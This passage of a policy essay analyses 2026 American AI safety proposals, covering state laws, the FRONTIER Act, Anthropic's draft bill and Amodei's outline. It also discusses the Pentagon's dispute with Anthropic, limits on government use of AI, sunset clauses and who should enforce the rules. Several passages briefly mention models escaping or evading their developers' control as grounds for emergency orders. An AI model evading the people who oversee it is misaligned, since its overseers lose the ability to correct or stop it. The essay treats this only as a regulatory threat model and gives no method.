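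Existing polls give some reason to doubt that COVID had a large effect on support for AI regulation. Republicans' confidence in scientists is about 20 points lower than in April 2020, but most Republicans still want AI rules. In the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, people with low trust in government supported regulating AI about as much as people with high trust. COVID could still have reduced support from an even higher level, or made people more hostile to emergency powers than to ordinary testing of AI systems.

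Researchers could also mistake the effects of older distrust for effects of the pandemic. Someone who resented vaccine mandates and now opposes AI licensing may have distrusted the government long before 2020. Researchers could partly address this by comparing parents in neighbouring school districts that reopened at different times. If the districts were otherwise similar, lower support for AI rules where schools stayed closed longer would suggest that the longer closures reduced support.

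A simpler approach would be an experiment in which researchers ask a random half of respondents about pandemic restrictions before asking everyone about AI disclosure, testing, licensing and emergency shutdowns. This would test the effect of reminding people of the pandemic, as the commentators do, rather than the effect of the pandemic itself. If the reminder lowered support for shutdowns and licensing but not for disclosure, that would suggest that the comparison makes people wary of official discretion more than of AI rules in general.

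## Who would gain power under the actual proposals

The charge that AI safety rules are a power grab combines the claim that the rules protect the largest companies with the claim that they strengthen the president and his officials. A bill could do one without the other. Large companies often want clauses that limit officials' power, while a clause that would seriously hurt those companies usually gives some official more power.

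California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are already state law. The main federal safety bill of 2026 was the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. Anthropic quietly circulated its own draft in Congress, and Politico published it in October. In November Dario Amodei outlined what he thought a law should contain.

| | SB 53 and RAISE | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's outline |
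|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Who can stop a model | Neither law gives anyone this power | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The government |
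| On what grounds | None | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Much the same | "Unacceptable risk to the public" |
| How a company can fight back | Contest a fine in court | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then a court | Argue in court before any order | A process still to be defined |
| What happens to stricter state laws | They are state laws | Overridden, with no end date | Overridden | Mostly allowed |

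### The state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, which costs at least tens of millions of dollars. Developers above the revenue threshold must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Each state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks the rules, for up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

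The bill New York's legislature originally passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that its definitions were vague and that a company might not get a chance to correct a faulty safety plan. Governor Kathy Hochul had the ban removed as a condition of signing, and the final law is much closer to California's.

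When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices" that frontier developers already followed, so the law placed little new burden on the leading companies. A critic could say the industry wrote the law for itself, but the law also stops a company from quietly dropping those practices, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

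The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold as the state laws and gives larger developers more duties. Any frontier developer must publish a report on a new model and tell the government about serious incidents. Developers above the thresholds in the table must also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register with the Commerce Department. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a group that includes Google and Meta but hardly any start-ups. These companies must hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to assess their safety at least every six months.

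Registration is not licensing in the sense that libertarians fear, because the department has no power to turn a company away. A developer can release a model without asking permission, and the government has to act if it wants to stop it. The procedure would work as follows:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must give the company a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
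2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which can stop the company from developing, releasing or even using the model internally. The order lasts up to 45 days. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days.
3. If the danger remains, the Secretary can issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding each time.
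4. The company can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

A company that ignores an order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks one faces up to 10 years in prison.

The definition of catastrophic risk partly addresses the libertarian objection to official discretion. The harm must meet a threshold for deaths or damage and come from a single incident in which a model helps someone make a weapon, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. An official could not honestly use this definition against a model for its answers about vaccines or elections.

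A dishonest official would have more freedom to act. Until there is a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges, so a company might lose 45 days before any judge considered whether the danger was real. The Secretary would also run the hearing on the Secretary's own order. The bill creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary must consult but can overrule.

The July text would also override state laws on frontier developers' safety disclosures, audits and incident reports, with no end date. It would still let states protect children and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan had limited its override to three years. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Trahan seems to have changed course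 since that draft, because Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in December that her bill would not override stronger state laws.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk above roughly the same thresholds of death and damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

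The procedure is very different from the FRONTIER Act's. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue an order rather than issuing one itself, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, pointed out that the court would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model unblocked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quoted his criticism and concluded that the draft arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was.

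Evaluators would be weaker too. Under Anthropic's draft, companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and the FRONTIER Act allows the same for its yearly audits. But Anthropic's draft would also let evaluators certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

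In June, Anthropic proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies so that no company could choose a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It also argued that Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict. A spokesperson said the leaked bill represented the June proposals, but the bill's self-certification is hard to reconcile with them.

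The draft would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, but not child safety laws. It also went further than the FRONTIER Act by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Because the states were shut out and the Commerce Department could not update the rules, only Congress could have made them stricter.

After safety advocates attacked the draft, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas in legal form, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it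 is asking for, so Anthropic must have been fairly comfortable with a weak law.

### What Amodei proposed six weeks later

On 30 November, Amodei asked for a much stronger law. He wanted companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.

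He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to stop AI from building its own successors faster than people can check them. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version on itself.

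The provision most important to the dispute over power would let the government block a model's training as well as its release if the model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". The danger would no longer have to be imminent, as the leaked draft required, and the government could initially act without a court. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, called the combination of testing and capability limits close to a licence to train. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay the same day that also supported limits on AI's capabilities but gave the government no part in enforcing them.

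Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland supports the blocking power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls, because nobody can yet reliably measure how dangerous a model is. A court could check whether an agency followed the procedure, but it would struggle to judge whether a risk was "unacceptable". Ordinary libertarian objections to discretion are therefore stronger against Amodei's outline than against the FRONTIER Act.

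Amodei reversed Anthropic's position on state regulation. He wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could go further in most areas. Erick Erickson had complained about Amodei's September essay, which did not mention product liability. Amodei replied that companies should still have to pay for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every AI rule.

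The criticism in October may have changed Anthropic's mind, or the company may have always wanted more than it thought Congress would pass. A suspicious reader will notice that it asked for less in private than in public. The best test is whether Anthropic's lobbyists now give congressional offices a bill that matches the essay.

### Do the rules protect large companies?

The state laws and the federal FRONTIER Act give little support to the main worry of David Sacks and the R Street Institute, which is that safety rules will crush small competitors. A developer with $20 million in annual revenue, like the hypothetical one described earlier, would be exempt from their main duties. The federal bill would require only companies that spend at least about $333 million a year on AI to publish a safety framework. If compliance cost such a company $6 million a year, it would add less than 2 percent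 to that spending.

The thresholds may even exempt too much. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers require revenue as well as spending, so an independent laboratory that spent $20 billion on a secret model but sold nothing could avoid the safety framework, the yearly audit and the outside assessments. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods made dangerous models cheap to build.

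Small companies still have one reason to worry, because the bill counts the computing power used to build an original model as well as any later changes to it. A start-up that customised a very large open model might count as a frontier developer and have to publish reports or face fines of up to $1 million a day. Congress could fix this by counting only the computing a company does itself.

The industry's political spending also suggests that large companies do not, as a group, want strict rules. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have donated to Leading the Future, which opposes strict safeguards. Meta committed about $65 million to state elections in 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. The companies' allies then fought each other over Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act.

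But companies that spend against strict rules may still want a weak one. Leading the Future campaigns for a single national framework, which would free its donors from stricter state laws. Anthropic's leaked draft would have done the same for Anthropic. The draft posed little threat to small rivals, but it would have protected every large developer from strict evaluators, an agency that could tighten the rules, and most state safety laws. The public would get a law with "safety" in its title that protected companies from stronger rules. This is regulatory capture, but it is closer to what Greg Casar and Steve Bannon fear than to what Sacks describes.

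An antitrust exemption, which Sacks feared, could also protect the current leaders, but neither the FRONTIER Act nor Amodei's five legislative principles includes one. If the law required each company separately to slow down, the companies would not need an exemption, because they would be obeying a statute rather than making an agreement with each other.

Amodei's waiting period would probably hurt the leading company most, since it applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones and gives everyone else time to catch up. His preferred way of setting the pace is more convenient for Anthropic. In September he suggested either limiting the computing power companies use to make AI more capable or blocking models that became too capable without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second option. A limit on computing power would constrain a company however good its safety work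 was, whereas a test of safeguards favors whichever company can best persuade an agency that its models are safe. Anthropic has spent years building that reputation. Amodei's argument that companies should have a reason to improve safety is a good one, but it makes the independence of the agency and its evaluators very important.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can pressure a developer heavily without any AI safety law. Anthropic supplied its model Claude to the American military but would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

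Anthropic refused. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use to sabotage American systems. He also said military contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic. This threatened far more than one contract, because many of Anthropic's largest customers and suppliers also work for the Pentagon.

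Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related blacklisting. The company was still fighting the Pentagon in court when it published its proposals for AI legislation in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

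Officials used a procurement label to punish the company for safety policies that restricted government use of AI. This is close to the opposite of the usual fear that safety rules serve the state. Critics can reasonably conclude that officials willing to do this might also misuse a power to block models.

The same administration also showed that it could stop a model when it temporarily banned Claude Fable through an export control directive. Export controls are supposed to keep technology from foreigners, but Anthropic responded to this one by taking both Fable 5 and Mythos offline for everyone, including American customers. Anthropic said afterwards that the government should block models only through a fair and transparent process.

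These experiences probably explain much of the leaked bill. Hashim described the bill as a company's attempt to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. A company in that position has an obvious reason to want every blocking order to require a judge's approval, even if it believes some models are dangerous. The rule would protect its competitors equally, including any that behaved recklessly.

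### Do the rules enlarge executive power?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act add very little to government power. State officials receive reports and can sue over violations, but they cannot stop a model, and neither law gives the president any new power.

Anthropic's draft would give the Commerce Department a new reason to go to court, but the department would have to prove its case before it could act, and the court would owe officials no deference. On this point, the bill that looks most like a favor to companies is also the one likely to appeal most to libertarians who oppose official discretion, though its override of state laws would still move authority to Washington.

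The FRONTIER Act would enlarge the executive's formal power, because the Secretary of Commerce could halt a model before having to defend the decision. But it would also take some power away by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop any action outside that procedure. The Secretary would have to notify Congress of each order within three days and publish final orders, with secrets redacted.

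If this clause had been law when the administration banned Fable, officials who thought the model posed such a risk would have needed an emergency order. They would have had to identify the danger and give the company a way to get a hearing and go to court. This is an improvement over an export directive with no comparable procedure.

However, the clause applies only when officials cite imminent catastrophic risk as their reason for acting. The Pentagon gave a different reason for blacklisting Anthropic, so the company could not have used the clause against Hegseth. Officials could also avoid the new procedure by citing foreign espionage or general national security concerns. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the new safety powers would do little to restrain the state's own use of AI.

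Of the four proposals, Amodei's outline would probably give the executive the most power, since the government could block training without showing that a disaster was close. How much this would help a president depends on details Amodei left open, such as who would appoint the agency's head and whether a court could suspend its decisions.

Like the Sanders and Casar bill, the FRONTIER Act would give the decision to a member of the president's cabinet. If it had been in force in 2026, Trump's Commerce Secretary could have ordered Anthropic to stop work on a model the same year Trump told agencies to drop the company's products. A Democratic president's appointee would have the same power over Elon Musk's AI company.

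## Limits on government use and expiry dates

Congress could let officials stop a dangerous model and, in the same law, restrict how they use that power (a state-use limit) and how long they keep it (a sunset clause). Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser, wants people who distrust the state to write such restrictions themselves. He urged them in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, to "circumscribe, bound, narrow" the state's role in preventing catastrophes.

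### Bans and warrants

The simplest limit on government use is a ban on using AI for a particular purpose. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition. In 2025, Republican-controlled Texas passed an AI law that forbids public agencies from giving people social scores, meaning ratings of their general behaviour that could affect how officials treat them.

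A warrant requirement allows the use but makes officials first show a judge evidence about a particular person. The US Constitution already requires warrants for many searches, but this protection has large gaps. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, explains that in 1976 the Supreme Court let the government obtain bank records without a warrant, reasoning that people have less privacy in information that someone else holds. In 2018 the court gave more protection to a week of phone location data, but agencies can still buy similar data from commercial brokers. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop these purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. The gap matters more with AI, because software can read and connect records that no agency had the staff to go through.

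The executive branch can also limit its own use of AI. An April 2025 White House memo directed federal agencies to test AI before using it in ways that seriously affect people's rights or safety, and to stop using systems that did not meet its requirements. But the memo exempted national security systems, and any president can withdraw it without Congress's approval.

### Police and national security in the EU AI Act

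The European Union's AI Act has stricter limits on police. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring, the use of a person's profile or personality alone to predict that they will commit a crime, and the mass scraping of photographs to build facial recognition databases.

It also restricts live facial recognition in public places. Police may use the technology only to find missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must first pass its own law allowing this, and police need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if the request is rejected, they must stop and delete the data.

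The EU AI Act's limits do not cover AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states, so the Act could not easily have gone further. But it offers almost no protection to someone whose main fear is an intelligence agency, and the exemption gives governments a reason to describe police work as national security. The Act also relies on national governments to enforce limits on themselves, and it did not stop Hungary from allowing facial recognition at banned events.

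### Stopping safety powers from spreading

An AI law could forbid officials to consider a model's political answers when they judge its safety. The United States has had a similar rule for broadcasting since 1934, when Congress denied the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, any power of censorship. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC suspended Kimmel's show within hours. The ban did not prevent the threat, because broadcasters need the FCC's goodwill for licences and mergers. A speech clause in an AI law would be stronger if the law also gave officials so little discretion that companies did not need their goodwill.

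Another safeguard is to keep model testers separate from police and intelligence agencies. A tester who finds a way to make a model hack a bank could tell the company to fix the flaw, or tell a spy agency how to use it. CAISI, the American testing centre, is part of the civilian Commerce Department but works with defence and intelligence agencies on national security tests. Britain has moved its testers closer to the police. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a joint team with the Home Office, which oversees policing, to study criminal uses of AI.

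Complete separation would probably make the tests worse, because much of the expertise on weapons and cyberattacks is inside those agencies. The law could instead let them help design tests but bar them from receiving users' conversations or details of flaws the company has not yet fixed.

Such barriers can fail in an emergency. American law protects people's census answers from other agencies, but Congress suspended that protection in 1942. The next year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

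### When a judge should decide

Anthropic's draft bill would require officials to win in court before blocking a model, while the FRONTIER Act would let them act first. Existing surveillance laws offer a compromise by letting officials act at once but requiring them to ask for approval quickly.

| Power | Who acts first | When the case reaches a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model under Anthropic's draft | A judge | Before the order |
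| Emergency facial recognition under the EU AI Act | Police | Within 24 hours (or an independent authority decides) |
| Emergency national security wiretaps in the United States | The Attorney General | Within seven days |
| Blocking a model under the FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | After up to 45 days, if the company sues |

Going to court first can be quick. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. If a company has not yet released a model, waiting a day for a judge usually does little harm. A day could be too long if the model is already attacking other computers, and once a company publishes an open model, nobody can recall the copies.

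An emergency order that expired after seven days unless a judge confirmed it would cover both situations. Officials could act immediately, and the company would get a judge's review more than five weeks sooner than it might under the FRONTIER Act.

A judge's approval can become a formality, though. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves national security wiretaps in secret, turned down 11 of about 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012. That figure exaggerates how lenient the court was, because officials often changed a request after the judges objected, but the court usually heard only from the government. An AI company would have its own lawyers and engineers in court, so the judge would hear a real argument if the company could see the evidence.

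### What voters think of limits on the state

Americans dislike the idea of AI surveillance. Sharma (2026) reports that 76 percent of respondents to a poll by the campaign group ARI opposed letting the government force AI companies to provide unrestricted access to their technology for surveillance of citizens. Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that, in another survey, more voters disapproved than approved of every government use of AI they were asked about. The questions were about large federal contracts with technology companies for purposes such as policing and immigration, so both the government's involvement and the companies' may have put people off.

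Republican support for limits is weaker when the limits would restrict Trump's Pentagon. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), published by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington. The survey took place in February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
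|---|---|---|
| Technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagrees | 73% | 65% |
| Companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance, rather than having to give the military full access | 58% | 43% |
| Penalising Anthropic was government overreach (among people aware of the dispute) | 57% | 39% |

The second question mentioned national security as well as surveillance, so loyalty to Trump may not be the only reason for the drop. ITIF found that 44 percent of Republicans who knew about the dispute thought the penalties were necessary, so they were closely divided. Democrats might become less supportive of limits under a Democratic president. Legislators could reduce this problem by passing a limit that starts after the next presidential election, because neither party would yet know whom it will restrict.

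These polls measure support for limits on the state, but not whether such limits would make people more willing to accept AI safety rules. No published experiment appears to have tested that. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), from a group that favours AI safeguards, gives an idea of how many people still need persuading. In June, 1,007 likely voters read that government testing of advanced models could catch serious risks, but that critics feared it would give the government too much influence over private companies. Sixty-five percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats supported it. With Trump in office, a limit on the state might therefore reassure more Democrats than Republicans.

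### How a sunset clause works

A sunset clause normally involves four steps:

1. The law sets a date on which it, or part of it, will expire.
2. Before that date, someone reviews how the law has worked.
3. The legislature votes on whether to renew it, with or without changes.
4. If the legislature does nothing, the law expires.

The Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes a sunset clause in a single law from a general sunset law, which puts many agencies through regular reviews. In Texas, for example, a permanent commission reviews state agencies, and an agency closes unless the legislature renews it. In American states, the review cycle usually lasts four to twelve years, and legislative staff or state auditors do the reviews, according to Baugus and Bose (2015).

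*Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) describes a stricter version called a conditional sunset, in which a law expires unless an evaluation finds that it has worked. Such an evaluation would be difficult for AI safety rules. If no catastrophe happens in five years, the rules may have prevented one or there may never have been much danger. An evaluator could more easily check whether officials had used their powers fairly and whether companies' reports had revealed real problems.

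An AI bill could put an expiry date on any of several provisions. If the power to block models expired, the state would lose authority. If the companies' duty to report expired, the public would know less. If preemption, the ban on state rules, expired, states could regulate again. The worst combination for public safety would be for the federal duties to expire while the ban on state rules continued.

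### The Patriot Act

Congress put expiry dates on some of the most disputed surveillance powers it created after the 11 September 2001 attacks. One was Section 215, which let the government demand business records and "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or foreign intelligence investigation.

- **October 2001:** Congress passes the Patriot Act and sets Section 215 and 15 other powers to expire at the end of 2005.
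- **March 2006:** After two short extensions, Congress makes 14 of the 16 powers permanent. It extends Section 215 and "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, until the end of 2009.
- **2009–2011:** Congress passes four more extensions, the last of them to June 2015.
- **June 2013:** Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, reveals that the National Security Agency (NSA) has been using Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.
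- **June 2015:** The powers expire. A day later, Congress restores them until December 2019 but ends the bulk collection.
- **15 March 2020:** After one more extension, of three months, the powers expire again, and Congress does not restore them.

For more than a decade, Congress mostly extended the powers when the deadlines arrived. It renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011 while the NSA was secretly collecting the phone records, and few legislators fully understood how the agency was using the law. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew, warned in May 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" when they found out, but secrecy rules stopped him from explaining why. After Snowden's leak, the 2015 deadline gave reformers leverage because the powers would expire unless supporters accepted changes. A review of AI blocking powers would likewise need to include a public account of how officials had used them.

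The powers finally lapsed because the Senate did not pass the same bill as the House, which had approved a three-year extension. The House passed it without the usual committee revisions or any floor amendments, according to the digital rights group EFF. Liu notes that officials could still use the powers after they lapsed, in investigations that had begun before the deadline. Most of the rest of the Patriot Act had become permanent long before, so agencies kept most of the powers the act had given them, according to EPIC's *PATRIOT Act*.

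### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant, which also gives it the messages of Americans in contact with them. Congress created the power in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024, a House amendment to require a warrant before officials searched the data for Americans' messages failed on a 212–212 tie. That year's renewal was for only two years, and Congress later postponed the deadline from April to 12 June 2026.

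This time Congress missed the deadline. Seven Republican senators joined Democrats to defeat an extension, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026), and the House also failed to pass one. Section 702 then expired for the first time, even though the government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026).

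The FISA 702 surveillance authority expired mainly because of political disputes, not a careful review. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) recounts that Democratic support for renewal collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and housing official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blamed Trump for tying the renewal to an unrelated voting bill that he could not pass.

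The surveillance didn't stop when the law expired, because earlier court orders let agencies continue it until 17 March 2027. A sunset clause for AI could avoid this by ending any orders issued under a power on the date the power expires.

By November, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to finish before the new Congress met in January, because it would pass "a very different 702". For the same reason, privacy campaigners wanted to wait. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. The deadline has given opponents a chance to bargain, though they have not yet won a warrant requirement.

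Most voters seem unhappy with the existing surveillance law. In a March 2026 poll by Demand Progress (2026), which campaigns against such surveillance, only 12 percent of 1,251 likely voters wanted Congress to renew warrantless surveillance powers without reforms. The share was 17 percent among Republicans, even though their party held the White House.

### Do expiry dates lead to real reviews?

Temporary laws expire more often than the American surveillance record suggests. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that the share of new Israeli laws that were temporary rose from 3.5 percent in the first parliament to 15.4 percent in the nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws expired, but the findings challenged the theory that legislators use such laws to experiment and learn what works.

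Sunset reviews take time and money. Underhill and Ayres cite a 1990 survey in which twelve American states had given up regular reviews, partly because of the cost, heavy lobbying and low public participation. States had also closed fewer agencies than supporters had hoped. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Clauses Lead to Political Power Plays, but Some Good Government* describes the process mainly as a way for a legislature to stop agencies from getting too close to the governor. That may suit people who fear executive power over AI, but it is not the same as a careful study of whether a rule works.

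Quandt argues in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that sunsets work best when people believe the law could really expire and legislators must actively choose to renew it. Otherwise, the date becomes symbolic. Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, but the Patriot Act's early extensions fit this conclusion well.

### The case against expiry dates

An expiry date also gives the companies a second chance to defeat a rule, and this time they only need Congress to do nothing. The federal assault weapons ban, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed this way in 2004 when its supporters could not get Congress to renew it. Later attempts to restore it failed. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation in American states. That finding may appeal to libertarians,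 but it should worry anyone who wants lasting controls on frontier models. Leading the Future, the industry-funded political committee, would know years in advance when to spend its money.

Legislators may benefit too, since companies that want a law to continue or expire have a reason to keep donating. Underhill and Ayres discuss this concern and the possibility that temporary laws discourage long-term investment. A company might not build an expensive safety team to satisfy a rule that could expire in three years. The United States would also find it harder to promise China a lasting slowdown if the law behind the promise was about to expire.

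AI may become more dangerous as it improves, so a law with an expiry date could lapse at the worst time. But a permanent law written for the models of 2026 could soon be out of date, and Congress rarely returns to old laws without a deadline. A reasonable compromise would be to make companies' reporting and testing duties permanent, but let the power to block models expire unless Congress renewed it. Libertarians would get an end date for the power they fear most, and the industry could not remove every safeguard by waiting. Safety advocates would still take a risk, since the power to stop a dangerous model might be the one the country most needed.

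### Do expiry dates win support?

The best direct test of expiry dates had discouraging results. In late 2019, Underhill and Ayres showed each of 1,639 American adults a proposed law about drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The laws were liberal (such as allowing supervised drug injection sites), conservative (such as raising penalties for drug possession) or neutral. They randomly gave each participant a version with no expiry date, a five-year limit unless Congress renewed the law, or a five-year limit unless the health department certified that it had worked.

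Neither kind of limit increased support overall, even though participants were less likely to expect Congress to keep a failed law if it had an expiry date. Both kinds made liberals more supportive of conservative laws but did not make conservatives more supportive of liberal ones.

If conservatives see AI licensing as a liberal policy, an expiry date may therefore do little to persuade them. But the experiment was not designed to measure differences between liberals and conservatives very precisely, and the participants were online volunteers. Expiry dates might matter more when a law gives officials emergency powers, since the Polish pandemic study linked fear of permanent restrictions to lower compliance.

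Legislators may respond more to expiry dates than voters do. Underhill and Ayres cite a study by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel of 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007–2009, in which 13 percent of bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5 percent of permanent ones. Part of this gap may exist because Congress often puts time limits on routine bills that would pass anyway. Using a statistical model, Fagan and Bilgel still estimated that adding a time limit raised a bill's chance of passing by about 60 percent, for example from 5 to 8 percent. An expiry date could therefore help an AI safety bill pass without making distrustful voters like it more. No published experiment appears to have tested an expiry date on an AI law, or checked whether people who score high on the anti-establishment scale respond differently.

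## Who should enforce the rules: states, agencies, outside experts or courts

Expiry dates and limits on government use restrict what an enforcer may do, but someone still has to check the models and act when a company breaks the rules. A federal agency, state officials, independent auditors or the courts could do this, though each choice would ease one kind of suspicion and raise another.

### Whom voters trust

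In October 2026, Navigator Research asked Americans to pick up to three bodies that they most trusted to regulate AI.

| Most trusted to regulate AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency, similar to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
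| None of those listed | 17% |

Only a third picked the agency in Navigator's poll, but MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Both results can be right. Navigator asked for favourites, so someone who would gladly accept an agency may have left it out because they trusted others more. People can also want an agency they don't trust much, because only government can force a company to do anything.

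The descriptions differed too. "Bipartisan" implies that neither party will control the agency. That matters because Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Navigator didn't describe its agency as bipartisan, and the comparison with the FDA may have put off people who resented vaccine policy. Navigator's "independent experts" had no name, budget or record that people could object to.

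But Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025) supports Navigator's result. It found that Americans in both parties trusted independent experts to create guardrails, while trust in government and industry had stopped growing. Fathom promotes independent checks on AI and sponsored a California bill to set them up, so it has an interest in that finding.

### A federal agency

A federal agency can write detailed rules, inspect companies anywhere in the country and fine them. It can also see classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks. These powers address the suspicion that AI companies will police themselves, but they also raise the fear that whoever controls the agency will use it against opponents.

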